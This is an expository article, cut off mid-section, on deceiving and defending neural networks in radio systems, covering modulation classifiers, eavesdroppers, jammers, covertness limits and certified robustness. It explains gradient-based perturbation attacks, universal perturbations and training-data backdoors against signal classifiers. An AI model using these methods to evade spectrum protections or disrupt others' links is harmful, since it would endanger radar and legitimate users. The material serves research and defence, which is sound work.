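# Security of deep learning in radio systems against eavesdropping and jamming

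## How neural networks read radio signals, and who tries to deceive them

The security of deep learning in radio systems concerns how people can deceive neural networks that process radio signals, and how to protect against this. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples rather than derived by an engineer. Radios now use neural networks to identify the type of a received signal, recognise individual transmitters, recover data from a distorted signal and avoid interference. An eavesdropper, an unintended receiver that tries to detect, classify or decode a transmission, can use one to sort the signals it picks up. A jammer, a transmitter that deliberately interferes with others' reception, can use one to choose when and where to transmit. Each side can therefore try to deceive the other's networks, and the same mathematics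 can be used to attack one link and protect another.

### From a radio wave to a label

A transmitter carries data by changing the amplitude, frequency or phase (position within the cycle) of a radio wave. Modulation is the rule that maps bits onto those changes. The wave holds each state for a short interval called a symbol. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) switches between two opposite phases and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits. QAM64 combines amplitude and phase into 64 states and carries six bits, but the states lie so close together that a little noise can turn one into its neighbour. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists frequency-shift keying for Bluetooth, phase-shift keying for satellite links and Wi-Fi, and QAM for 4G and 5G phones.

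A receiver measures the incoming wave at regular intervals and stores two numbers each time. The in-phase number, I, gives the part of the wave that is in step with a reference oscillator in the receiver, and the quadrature number, Q, gives the part that is a quarter of a cycle out of step. Together they determine the wave's amplitude and phase. Each I/Q sample can be plotted as a point on a plane, and engineers call this plot a constellation. If the receiver samples at the right instants, BPSK appears as two clusters, QPSK as four and QAM64 as an eight-by-eight grid. Radio neural networks usually take a stream of I/Q samples as input.

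What arrives differs from what left the antenna. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, start from the textbook model

r(t) = c · s(t) + n(t)

in which s is the transmitted signal, c a constant loss along the path and n random noise. Real links add more. The oscillators and sampling clocks of two separate radios never agree exactly, so the constellation rotates and the sampling instants drift. Reflections from walls and vehicles arrive as delayed copies that smear one symbol into the next, and movement shifts the frequency. The term radio channel covers everything that changes a signal's strength, phase and timing between transmitter and receiver.

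Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB), ten times the base-ten logarithm of their ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power. At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, at 20 dB it is a hundred times as strong, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. Users of a link care about the bit error rate (BER), the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. Error-correcting codes send redundant bits to repair errors, but only up to a limit.

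A modulation classifier is a program that identifies the modulation of a received signal. Much of the security literature attacks a small network from O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, which *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) calls VT-CNN2. Its input is a table of 2 rows (I and Q) and 128 columns (time). At roughly eight samples per symbol, the window holds between 8 and 16 symbols. The first layer slides 256 filters, each three samples long, along each row. Each filter gives a large output wherever the signal resembles its pattern. A second layer of 80 filters combines these outputs across both rows, so it can respond to I and Q jointly. A layer of 256 units then computes weighted combinations of the results, and a last layer produces a number for each of the 11 modulations the network can identify. These numbers sum to one, and the network chooses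 the modulation with the largest number.

The design borrows from the matched filter, a classical receiver stage that compares the incoming signal with a known template and whose output peaks where the two line up. O'Shea and colleagues expected training to produce many such templates without anyone specifying them. Training uses a loss function, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. An algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

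On their test signals, the network identified the correct modulation 87.4% of the time across all SNRs. At low SNR, it matched the accuracy of the best classifiers with hand-designed features at SNRs 2.5 to 5 dB lower; above about +5 dB, the two approaches performed alike. Some errors remained even at +18 dB because some of the signals resemble each other. The four points of QPSK are also points of 8PSK, so a short stretch of 8PSK can be indistinguishable from QPSK. Broadcast-style FM and AM look alike when the speaker pauses and only a carrier tone remains. Newer networks still make errors. When Huang and colleagues ran eight architectures ten times each on the standard 11-modulation dataset, the best accuracy was 91.59%, at an SNR of 12 dB, and QAM16 and QAM64 were the pair most often confused. An attack that cuts a classifier's accuracy to 50% therefore starts from around 90% at best,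 and from much less in heavy noise.

### Where radios use neural networks

Spectrum sharing is a civilian use with strict rules. In the US band around 3.5 GHz, Navy radar has priority, and commercial networks may transmit only where the radar is absent. Baduwal and Paudel (2026), in *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band*, describe the coastal sensors used to enforce this. The sensors must detect radar with 99% probability within 60 seconds, even when its signal is very weak, and a central system then orders commercial transmitters to stop or adjust. Researchers have built deep networks for the sensing step, and two of those in the survey exceed or approach 99% accuracy when the radar signal is 17 to 20 dB above interference and noise. Most such systems were developed in controlled environments with labelled data, and Baduwal and Paudel doubt that they all carry over to live conditions. An attacker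 could benefit from causing either kind of error, since a false detection clears commercial users off the band and a missed one exposes the radar to interference.

Signals intelligence, the collection of information from other people's transmissions, is the older use of modulation classifiers. In December 2018 the U.S. Army announced prototypes to help officers sift the growing volume of signals their sensors pick up (*Army integrates artificial intelligence and machine learning for electronic warfare*). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined spectrum monitoring with device identification in its *Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems* programme.

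Radio fingerprinting identifies an individual transmitter by the small imperfections of its hardware. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) lists mismatch between the I and Q branches, an oscillator slightly off its nominal frequency, and an amplifier that distorts strong signals. Unlike a software identity, which can be copied, these flaws are part of the device. However, a network may learn the channel along with the hardware. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a network trained on four devices at one time and place that consistently mistook device 2 for device 4 at another, often with a probability above 90%, even though nobody had attacked it. The survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) distinguishes between naming a device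 on a fixed list and the harder tasks of recognising that a device is not on the list and flagging anomalies.

In a learned receiver, a neural network does channel estimation, demodulation or decoding. In *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven … Neural Receiver*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one for 5G. It takes in the received samples and pilots, which are known reference symbols that show how the channel has altered the signal. It estimates how likely each bit is to be a one and passes these estimates to an ordinary error-correcting decoder. Chen and colleagues trained it on channels simulated from a 3D model of one corridor, then tested it in that corridor with real radios. Around a corner, out of sight of the base station, it delivered 16.2 Mb/s, compared with 4.1 Mb/s for a conventional receiver and 2.4 Mb/s for a neural receiver trained on standard channel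 models. At the hardest position, the neural receiver trained on standard models delivered nothing, while the conventional receiver reached 3.4 Mb/s. A learned receiver can therefore perform worse than a conventional one when its training channels do not match the site. In *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026) retrained receivers on real signals from a laboratory, an office floor and an outdoor route, which substantially reduced error rates at those sites.

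Each of these networks does a single job. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards large models that researchers train once on mixed radio data, including I/Q samples, and then adapt to many tasks. Nearly all attack studies so far concern the older, single-task networks.

### The eavesdropper's four steps

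An intended receiver knows the signal's frequency, modulation and timing. An eavesdropper has to work these out, which it does in four steps.

1. Tune in: choose a band, point an antenna and sample what arrives.
2. Detect: decide whether the samples contain a transmission or only noise. The simplest detector compares the received energy with a threshold. It needs no knowledge of the signal, but noise and other transmitters easily mislead it.
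3. Extract features: isolate the signal in time and frequency and determine its properties, above all its modulation. The modulation classifier works here.
4. Demodulate: turn the samples back into bits with the method that fits the modulation.

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, assume almost the same chain for an eavesdropper who is not synchronised with the sender and has little advance information. A transmitter can try to break the chain at any point. It can transmit at too low a power to be detected, disguise its modulation, or cause too many bit errors for the eavesdropper to decode the signal. Encryption protects only what comes after step four, and an eavesdropper who gets no further than step three can still learn who is transmitting and track them.

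### How a small signal misleads a network

A perturbation is a small signal computed to make a neural network err. The standard recipe comes from image recognition and turns training around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. In the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, the altered input is

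x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(θ, x), y))

Here x is the original block of I/Q samples, y its true label, f the network with parameters θ, and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number for each entry in the input (256 for VT-CNN2), and each shows how a small change to that entry affects the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The attack then shifts every entry by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

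The method works because its small changes to the signal add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all 256 gradient entries. Random noise of the same power includes some changes that raise the loss and others that lower it, so most of its effect cancels. A perturbation far weaker than the noise already in the signal can therefore change the network's label even when that noise does not.

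For radio, ε has to express a power. Flowers and colleagues derive the conversion. With I and Q each moving by one unit, the sign pattern has a power of 2 per sample, so its energy per symbol is 2N for N samples per symbol. If the signal has an energy of 1 per symbol and the attacker wants a signal-to-perturbation ratio of R decibels, then

ε = √(10^(−R/10) / 2N)

The ratio R is signal power divided by perturbation power, so a higher R means a weaker perturbation. At 10 dB the perturbation is still large, with a tenth of the signal's power and about a third of its amplitude. At 20 dB it has a hundredth of the signal's power, which is a tenth of the noise power if the link's SNR is 10 dB.

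A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes along the way. The iterative version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever the accumulated perturbation exceeds the allowed power, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit, which is the projection. This version needs more computation but usually finds a more damaging perturbation for the same power. Either version can also aim for a chosen wrong label by lowering the loss for that label. The difficulty depends on how different the two formats are, so passing off QAM16 as QAM64 is likely to be easier than passing it off as FM.

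The one-step and iterative versions both require the network's parameters, so they are white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and typically trains a substitute network, computes the perturbation against it, and relies on the real target making similar mistakes. The one-step and iterative versions also require the exact samples x, which a transmitter knows for its own signal but an outsider rarely knows in time. A universal perturbation is computed in advance and works on many different signals, so the attacker does not need the exact samples.

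All of this is evasion, which means altering what a trained network receives. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training examples or their labels, so the network is faulty from the start. The most deliberate form of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a trigger the attacker chooses. For example, a network might classify every signal correctly except those that carry a certain faint tone. An evasion attacker needs access to the signal path while the network is in use, whereas a poisoning attacker needs access to the training data or to whoever supplies the trained network. Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker only has to send the trigger.

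### What changes when the input is a radio signal

In image recognition, a perturbation counts as small if a person does not notice it. People do not look at I/Q samples, so Flowers and colleagues replace human perception with the power ratio and the BER. The power ratio matters because a transmitter has limited power, and any power used for the perturbation is unavailable for the message. The BER matters because a transmitter gains little from fooling an eavesdropper if it also corrupts the message for its intended receiver.

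Attacks on radio classifiers also differ from attacks on image classifiers in how the input is delivered. Someone who attacks an image classifier can usually submit the exact file and read the classifier's answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) explains that a radio attacker can do neither. The perturbation has to cross a channel that weakens it and rotates its phase, so a pattern computed for one phase may no longer fool the classifier. The receiver's hardware degrades the perturbation further, because its filters remove frequencies outside the band and its analog-to-digital converter rounds away fine detail. The attacker also cannot query the target's classifier and has to infer its decisions from the target's behavior, such as whether it transmits. If the attacker trains a substitute network, the training data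 come through the attacker's own channel, which differs from the target's.

Some features of radio favour the attacker. A single broadcast can reach several receivers, and an attacker with several antennas can strengthen the perturbation. Error-correcting codes can help a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, because they repair some of the bit errors that the perturbation causes at the intended receiver.

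How much of this applies depends on where the perturbation enters. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three places.

In an attack inside the eavesdropper's receiver, the attacker adds the perturbation directly to the classifier's digital input. No channel distorts the perturbation, and it never reaches the intended receiver, so it doesn't degrade the link. But an attacker with this access has already broken into the eavesdropper's equipment and could use simpler attacks. The case is useful for measuring the worst that can happen to a classifier.

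The sender can add the perturbation to its own signal at the transmitter, which keeps the two perfectly aligned. But both pass through the channel and the receiver's hardware, and the friendly receiver gets the perturbation as well. The smallest perturbation that works in theory tends to fail here because random channel effects can undo it, so the sender has to use a larger one and accept the extra bit errors.

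**A separate device** can send the perturbation, which then meets the signal only at the target's antenna. Its timing relative to the signal is unknown, so the pattern has to work at any time shift. But one well-powered unit can protect several small, battery-limited transmitters, and a directional antenna can aim the perturbation at the eavesdropper and spare the friendly receiver. Hostile jammers also work from this position. Flowers and colleagues tested only the other two positions.

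The "adversary" in their paper is a transmitter hiding from an eavesdropper, and they don't favour either side. Much of the later literature uses the same terms, so the "attacker" on a neural network is often the party protecting a private conversation, and a "defence" that makes the classifier harder to fool helps the eavesdropper. The terms have their usual meaning when a jammer deceives the classifier of a radio that is trying to share spectrum, so whether a successful attack is harmful depends on who owns the classifier.

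### The data behind most results

Researchers have tested a large share of these attacks on two public datasets from the same group, RadioML 2016.10A and RadioML 2018.01A. The older one is entirely synthetic. O'Shea and West made its digital signals from the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that ones and zeros were equally common, and its analogue signals from an episode of the podcast *Serial*. Software modulated this material in 11 ways, and a simulated channel added clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise. They then cut the result into pieces of 128 samples and scaled each to the same energy, so that a network could not use signal strength as a clue. In their paper on the classifier, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy argue that simulation is less of a compromise here than in other fields, since a real transmitter also generates its signal by a fixed procedure. A simulation still has to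 guess how the natural channel affects that signal.

RadioML 2018.01A has 24 modulations and pieces of 1,024 samples. DeepSig, the company that distributes both datasets, describes it as a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings, which are signals sent and received by real radios. *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) reports the experiments behind it. A deeper network, trained and tested on recordings at about 10 dB SNR, reached 95.6% accuracy. Networks trained only on simulated signals scored between 64% and 80% on the recordings. Retraining their last layers on real signals recovered about ten points, and the best of them reached 87%, compared with 94% on simulated data. This loss occurred under easy conditions, with the two radios almost next to each other indoors and using very stable clocks. If a classifier's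 accuracy drops this much between simulated and recorded signals without an attacker, one should not expect an attack's success rate in simulation to stay the same over the air.

Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, found further weaknesses in the RadioML datasets. The 2016 data apply the same sequence of channel effects to every modulation, so a network can learn to compensate for that one channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. Both datasets include examples at signal-to-noise ratios as low as −20 dB, where there is nothing to learn. On the 2018 data, a modern image-recognition network began to memorise the training examples immediately, and a larger version did no better, which suggests that the data are too simple for current networks. Their replacement, Sig53, has 53 signal types and more varied distortions,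 but it is also synthetic. Utrilla (2020), in *MIGOU-MOD*, re-recorded the 11 modulations of 2016.10A with real radios and corrected an error in the original AM signals. DeepSig itself now offers the RadioML sets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to collect real data for new work. The sets remain the standard benchmark because they allow results to be compared across papers.

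### Five kinds of evidence

Huang and colleagues describe the research on recognising communication signals as "mostly simulation, some OTA" (over the air). Claims about attacks and defences rest on a similar mix of studies, and each kind tests different things.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Derive a limit from stated assumptions about noise, channel and knowledge | What no opponent can exceed while the assumptions hold | Whether a real link meets the assumptions |
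| Stored signals | Alter files of I/Q samples or the training data | How fragile a network is when the attacker controls its input | Whether anyone could deliver the attack by radio |
| Simulated links | Pass signal and perturbation through a modelled channel | How fading, timing and missing knowledge weaken an attack, and its cost in BER | Hardware and surroundings outside the model |
| Real radios | Transmit and receive in a laboratory or outdoors | That an effect survives real equipment in that setting | Other distances, places and devices |
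| Field reports | Document conflicts, networks and products | What people deploy and what happened to it | Causes, since controlled comparisons are rare |

Some authors use these labels differently. Flowers and colleagues call their attacks from the transmitter "over the air", although they passed the signals through simulated receiver effects. By the table's definitions, that experiment belongs with the simulated links.

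## What can be proved about hiding, jamming and robust classification

A proof holds against every opponent that meets its assumptions, so theorems that predate neural networks in radio still apply to those networks. If no receiver can extract a message from a certain noisy signal, no neural network can either. Experiments give weaker assurance, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker used a poor method. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) found that standard gradient attacks on two neural 5G receivers did little more damage than random noise of the same power. These attacks were weak because the gradient faded to almost nothing on its way back through the error-correcting decoder. Attacks designed to avoid this problem raised the rate of lost data blocks by one to four orders of magnitude.

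### Secrecy from a noisier receiver

Wyner, in *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975), looked for a way to encode data so that an eavesdropper who picks up the transmission through a second noisy channel learns as little as possible. The sender and receiver share no key, and the eavesdropper knows the code, so extra noise is the eavesdropper's only handicap. In the simplest case the intended receiver gets every bit right and the eavesdropper gets a share p of them wrong. The sender can then convey up to

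h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

secret bits per transmitted bit. If the eavesdropper gets 11% of the bits wrong, this comes to about half a secret bit per transmitted bit.

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman (1978), in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, extended the result to Gaussian noise, the standard model of the random noise in a radio receiver. The secrecy capacity is the highest rate at which the receiver can decode reliably while the eavesdropper learns a vanishing share of the message. They proved that it equals

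C = ½ log₂(1 + S_r) − ½ log₂(1 + S_e)

bits per channel use. S_r and S_e are the SNRs of the receiver and the eavesdropper, as plain ratios rather than decibels. One channel use sends one real number, so an I/Q sample counts as two. Each term is the ordinary capacity of one link.

To reach this rate, the sender mixes the secret with random filler, sent at a rate that uses up the eavesdropper's whole capacity. The eavesdropper cannot work out the secret, because it could then decode the filler, the only remaining unknown, and would have received more information than its channel can carry.

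If the receiver has an SNR of 20 dB and the eavesdropper 10 dB, their capacities are 3.33 and 1.73 bits per use, so 1.60 bits per use can be sent secretly. Extra power helps little because it strengthens both signals, and with a 10 dB gap the secret rate can never exceed 1.66 bits per use. At very low power, 90% of the link's capacity is available for secrets.

The weakness is that the sender has to know the eavesdropper's SNR, which a silent eavesdropper does not reveal. If the eavesdropper in this example halves its distance to the sender in open space, its SNR rises by 6 dB and the secrecy capacity falls to 0.65 bits. A sender that continues at 1.60 bits then leaks at least 59% of the message. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman gave a similar warning and suggested cases where the intended receiver's SNR is tens of decibels above the eavesdropper's, such as stray emissions from a computer terminal.

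### Hiding that anyone is transmitting

An eavesdropper who can't read a message may still detect it. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) derives how much a sender can transmit undetected. The eavesdropper records n channel uses and decides whether they contain noise alone or noise plus a signal. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real transmission. Blind guessing gives α + β = 1. The sender wants α + β to stay above 1 − η, for some small η, even if the eavesdropper uses the best possible test.

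Under this condition, the number of bits the sender can deliver reliably grows as √n, a result known as the square root law. A transmission four times as long carries only twice as many hidden bits, so the hidden rate per channel use falls towards zero as n grows.

The law follows from how evidence accumulates. When a signal of power P hides in noise of power σ², each channel use gives the eavesdropper statistical evidence of about P²/4σ⁴, and the evidence from n uses adds up. Bash and colleagues convert the total into a limit on any detector:

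1 − (α + β) ≤ (P / 2σ²) · √(n/2)

To hold the right-hand side at η, the sender must lower P in proportion to 1/√n. Capacity is proportional to power when the signal is this weak, so n channel uses carry data in proportion to n/√n = √n.

With a million channel uses and η = 0.1, the bound keeps the signal about 35 dB below the eavesdropper's noise. If the intended receiver's noise is equally strong, the capacity formula allows roughly 200 bits. In a band 1 MHz wide, the transmission takes half a second, and two seconds would allow about 400 bits. This is enough for a position report or a short order.

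As n grows, a sender that tries to exceed the square root rate will either be caught or fail to get its message through reliably. A plain energy detector is enough to catch it. The average of the squared readings fluctuates by about σ²√(2/n), so a long recording reveals even a slight excess of power. The eavesdropper therefore doesn't need a neural network, and the energy detector can still catch a sender that transmits above the limit and fools a neural detector. Spreading the signal over a wider band only adds channel uses, so the same law applies.

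The sender needs to know a lower bound on the eavesdropper's noise power, and can use the thermal noise of the best available receiver. Sender and receiver also need a shared secret, which in the original proof is a codebook used for a single message. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives the exact constant in front of √n and shows the same scaling for a wide class of channels with discrete symbols. The overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that on such channels a key of about √n bits is enough, and that no key is needed if the intended receiver has a better channel than the eavesdropper. It also reports an exception to the √n scaling, in which messages carried by the timing of a queue can keep a constant hidden rate if the key is large enough.

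### Choosing a channel when someone is jamming

Suppose that in each time slot a radio picks one of N channels and a jammer blocks one, and neither knows the other's choice. A radio that chooses uniformly at random, independently of its past choices, gets through with probability 1 − 1/N (90% with ten channels), whatever the jammer does.

No strategy guarantees the radio a higher success rate than choosing uniformly at random among the N channels. If the radio favours one channel, the jammer can block that channel every time, so a radio that uses one channel 40% of the time can be limited to a 60% success rate. The jammer can also limit any radio to 1 − 1/N by choosing channels uniformly at random. The value of the game is therefore exactly 1 − 1/N, and a learning jammer can do better only if the radio is predictable.

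A radio can use all its channels equally often and still be predictable. If it steps through ten channels in a fixed order, it spends 10% of its time on each, but a jammer that learns the order can block every transmission. Predictability is better measured by how often the jammer can guess the next channel from everything it has observed. If the sender and receiver share a good pseudo-random sequence over N channels, the jammer guesses correctly only 1/N of the time, and more training data does not help it. The trained jammers that succeed in simulations exploit radios that switch channels in more regular patterns.

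Real radios often have a reason to be regular, because changing channel costs time. Im and Lee (2021), in *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, cite a settling time of 7.6 milliseconds for one Wi-Fi chipset. In their game a radio earns a reward for each successful slot, loses something when jammed and pays for each hop. They let the two sides improve in turn:

1. The jammer starts by scanning channels at random. The radio does best to stay where it is until the jammer hits it, since hopping costs something and gives no protection.
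2. Against a radio that stays, the jammer does best to sweep through all channels without repeating any. With ten channels and one scanned per slot, the radio's risk is 10% in its first slot on a channel, 20% in the sixth if it has escaped so far, and 100% in the tenth.
3. The radio responds by leaving after a set number of slots, even if nothing has happened.

Im and Lee proved that, with the right number of slots, neither the radio nor the jammer gains by changing its strategy. This assumes that the radio does not know the order of the jammer's sweep. They point out that the radio could eventually learn the order, and the jammer would then also have to become unpredictable.

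Other versions of the game let both sides divide their power among channels instead of picking single ones. In *Jamming in multiple independent Gaussian channels as a game* (2018), both sides know the noise in every channel exactly. In the unique equilibrium, the jammer fills the quietest channels with interference up to a common level, and the transmitter then does the same on top of the combined noise and jamming. *Shannon meets von Neumann* (2018) also treats error-correcting coding as a game. The jammer picks the channel's state at random and holds it for a whole block. As the blocks get longer, the highest success rate the radio can guarantee approaches the lowest the jammer can enforce.

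### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a provable resistance to perturbations. The receiver makes many copies of an incoming block, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following. If the classifier gives that label with probability p, above one half, under noise of standard deviation σ in each real dimension, then no perturbation with a norm below

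R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. The norm is the square root of the perturbation's total energy over the block, and R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99.

A perturbation of norm d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance d. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud correctly, the one with the lowest accuracy after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to it. Its accuracy falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = R. This bound holds for any network and any way of finding the perturbation, so it covers white-box, black-box and universal attacks. It also holds for any channel between the attacker and the receiver, because d is measured at the receiver.

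Consider a block of 128 complex samples with a total energy of 128, the input length of the small classifier that most attack studies use. The signal has a power of 1 per sample and a norm of √128 ≈ 11.3. Let the receiver add noise at an SNR of 10 dB. The noise power is 0.1 per complex sample, or 0.05 per real dimension, so σ = √0.05 ≈ 0.224. If the classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies, then

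R = 0.224 × 1.28 ≈ 0.287

and the signal-to-perturbation ratio at this radius is 20 log₁₀(11.3/0.287) ≈ 32 dB. The certificate covers perturbations with less than about a 1,500th of the signal's power.

An attacker might well use a perturbation of norm 3, which is 11.5 dB below the signal. To certify against it at p = 0.9, the receiver would need σ = 3/1.28 ≈ 2.34, which means a noise power of about 11 per complex sample and an SNR near −10 dB. Classifiers are rarely right 90% of the time in such noise; the best network that Huang and colleagues tested barely reached 90% at 12 dB. Even after ideal averaging over the eight samples of each symbol, the noise would be stronger than the signal, so the receiver would have little chance of telling QAM16 from QAM64.

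The same arithmetic gives a general rule for a block of n complex samples, with all ratios in decibels:

certified signal-to-perturbation ratio = SNR + 10 log₁₀(2n) − 20 log₁₀ Φ⁻¹(p)

For n = 128 and p = 0.9, the last two terms add up to 22 dB, so the certified perturbation is about 22 dB weaker than the added noise, whatever the SNR. At p = 0.99 it is still 17 dB weaker. The receiver can only certify against strong perturbations by adding even stronger noise to its own input. This is less of a problem for images, since a high-resolution picture remains recognisable under heavy noise. A longer radio block helps only as far as it lets the classifier work at a lower SNR.

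A particular network may withstand perturbations much larger than the theorem's radius, but smoothing can't guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can follow from p alone, because some classifier with the same p would fail just beyond the theorem's radius.

Computation sets another limit because the receiver has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a small image and 110 seconds for a large one. Even if all the copies agree, the certified radius is only about 4σ at 99.9% confidence. In the 10 dB example, this is a perturbation 22 dB below the signal. A radio that takes a million samples per second fills a block of 128 in about an eighth of a millisecond, so it would have to certify stored examples in advance and rely on a quick vote in operation.

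Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, tried such a vote with 20 copies. For one perturbed QAM64 signal, the vote was 14 to 6 in favour of QAM64, which was too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. For another, all 20 copies were classified correctly. They call the second result certified but report no radius. Twenty unanimous votes would support a radius of about 1.1σ, which is only about 0.0011 with their σ of 0.001. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that the generic method ignores the specific features of modulation classification, and adapts the method to use them. How much smoothing helps against actual attacks has to be measured in comparative tests of defences.

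### Verifying neural decoders

Formal verification bounds a network's output for every input in a given set. The simplest method gives each number in the input a lowest and a highest value and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. The resulting bound always holds but is often far too wide, because the method does not track which values can occur together. Shen and Li (2025), in *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks*, used interval analysis to bound how much attacks within a given power range can affect neural decoders for error-correcting codes.

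In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified a decoder that turns received radio symbols directly into an image. They bounded the average pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all noise within a set range and all phase errors up to a set angle. The first bounds for the largest decoder were uninformative because they were above 1, the maximum possible error. Retraining the decoder so that small input changes had less effect lowered the bound under noise alone to 0.08. Adding the constraint that a phase error rotates all symbols by the same angle lowered the median bound with phase errors from 0.46 to 0.27.

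With real radios, the worst observed error was 0.082, below the certified bound of 0.128. Nobody attacked the link in this test, so it checks the channel model, not resistance to jamming. The proof covers only transmissions in which the noise stays within three standard deviations in every dimension. That happens 99.7% of the time for a single dimension, but only about a quarter of the time for all 512 dimensions that the largest decoder receives. The decoder is also small, with 143,400 parameters, compared with 4.86 million in one of the 5G receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked.

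### What the proofs leave out

Most of these results assume steady noise of known strength. Bash and colleagues left for later work fading and interference from other transmitters, which are both common in cities. These can help a sender hide, because the eavesdropper becomes less sure what an empty channel looks like, but they also make it harder for the sender to calculate a safe power. Le and colleagues had to measure their channel first and set the permitted phase error to cover 99% of the test tones, so their guarantee depends on the channel behaving as it did during that measurement.

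An opponent may also do things that the theorem rules out. The eavesdropper in the square root law only listens, but a real one could move closer or interfere to provoke a stronger transmission. The jammer in the channel-choice game picks a channel before it knows which one the radio is using. The 1 − 1/N limit does not apply to a jammer that can scan the whole band and react within the slot, and hopping then helps only if the radio finishes before the jammer responds. Against a smoothed classifier, an attacker can use more power than the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues also describe a subtler attack in which a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier often abstains. Abstaining can be as bad as a wrong label for a radio that needs an answer before it may transmit.

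Real hardware produces signals and faults that the equations omit. The square root law treats each transmission as a series of independent numbers with ideal pulse shapes. Practical pulses take up some extra bandwidth, and an eavesdropper who samples faster can look for the regular rhythm of the symbols, which noise lacks. Bash and colleagues list this as an open problem. In the radio test by Le and colleagues, higher power and gain settings overloaded the receiver's analog-to-digital converter, and the clipping destroyed the structure of the transmitted frames. A jammer strong enough to overload a receiver can therefore defeat the decoder without computing a perturbation, and no bound on the neural network covers that case.

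## Experiments on stored signals: altered inputs and altered training data

The simplest way to test how easily someone can deceive a radio system's neural network is to edit its data. Researchers add a perturbation to stored I/Q samples before passing them to the network, or they alter the training set before the network learns from it. Because nothing has to be transmitted, the attacker has far more control than a jammer would. These experiments are cheap, easy to repeat and still common. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence this way, on stored signals from RadioML 2018.01A with an SNR of 10 dB.

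### An early universal perturbation

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked the small VT-CNN2 network using the older RadioML data, which contain 220,000 signals. They trained the network on half of the signals and tested it on the other half.

Their first attack requires the network's parameters and the exact signal. For each wrong label, it computes how to change the signal to make that label more likely, then searches for the smallest step in that direction that changes the network's answer. It keeps the label that needs the least power. The fast gradient sign method always uses all the power it is allowed, so this search gives a better estimate of the minimum power needed to change the answer.

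When the perturbation was as strong as the noise already in the signal, the network misclassified every signal at all three SNRs tested. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation this strong is 10 dB weaker than the signal. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still lowered accuracy considerably.

Sadeghi and Larsson then looked for a universal perturbation. They computed the gradient for a small set of signals (50 in their timing test) and used principal component analysis to find the direction these gradients had most in common. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image recognition. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, the perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power did much less damage.

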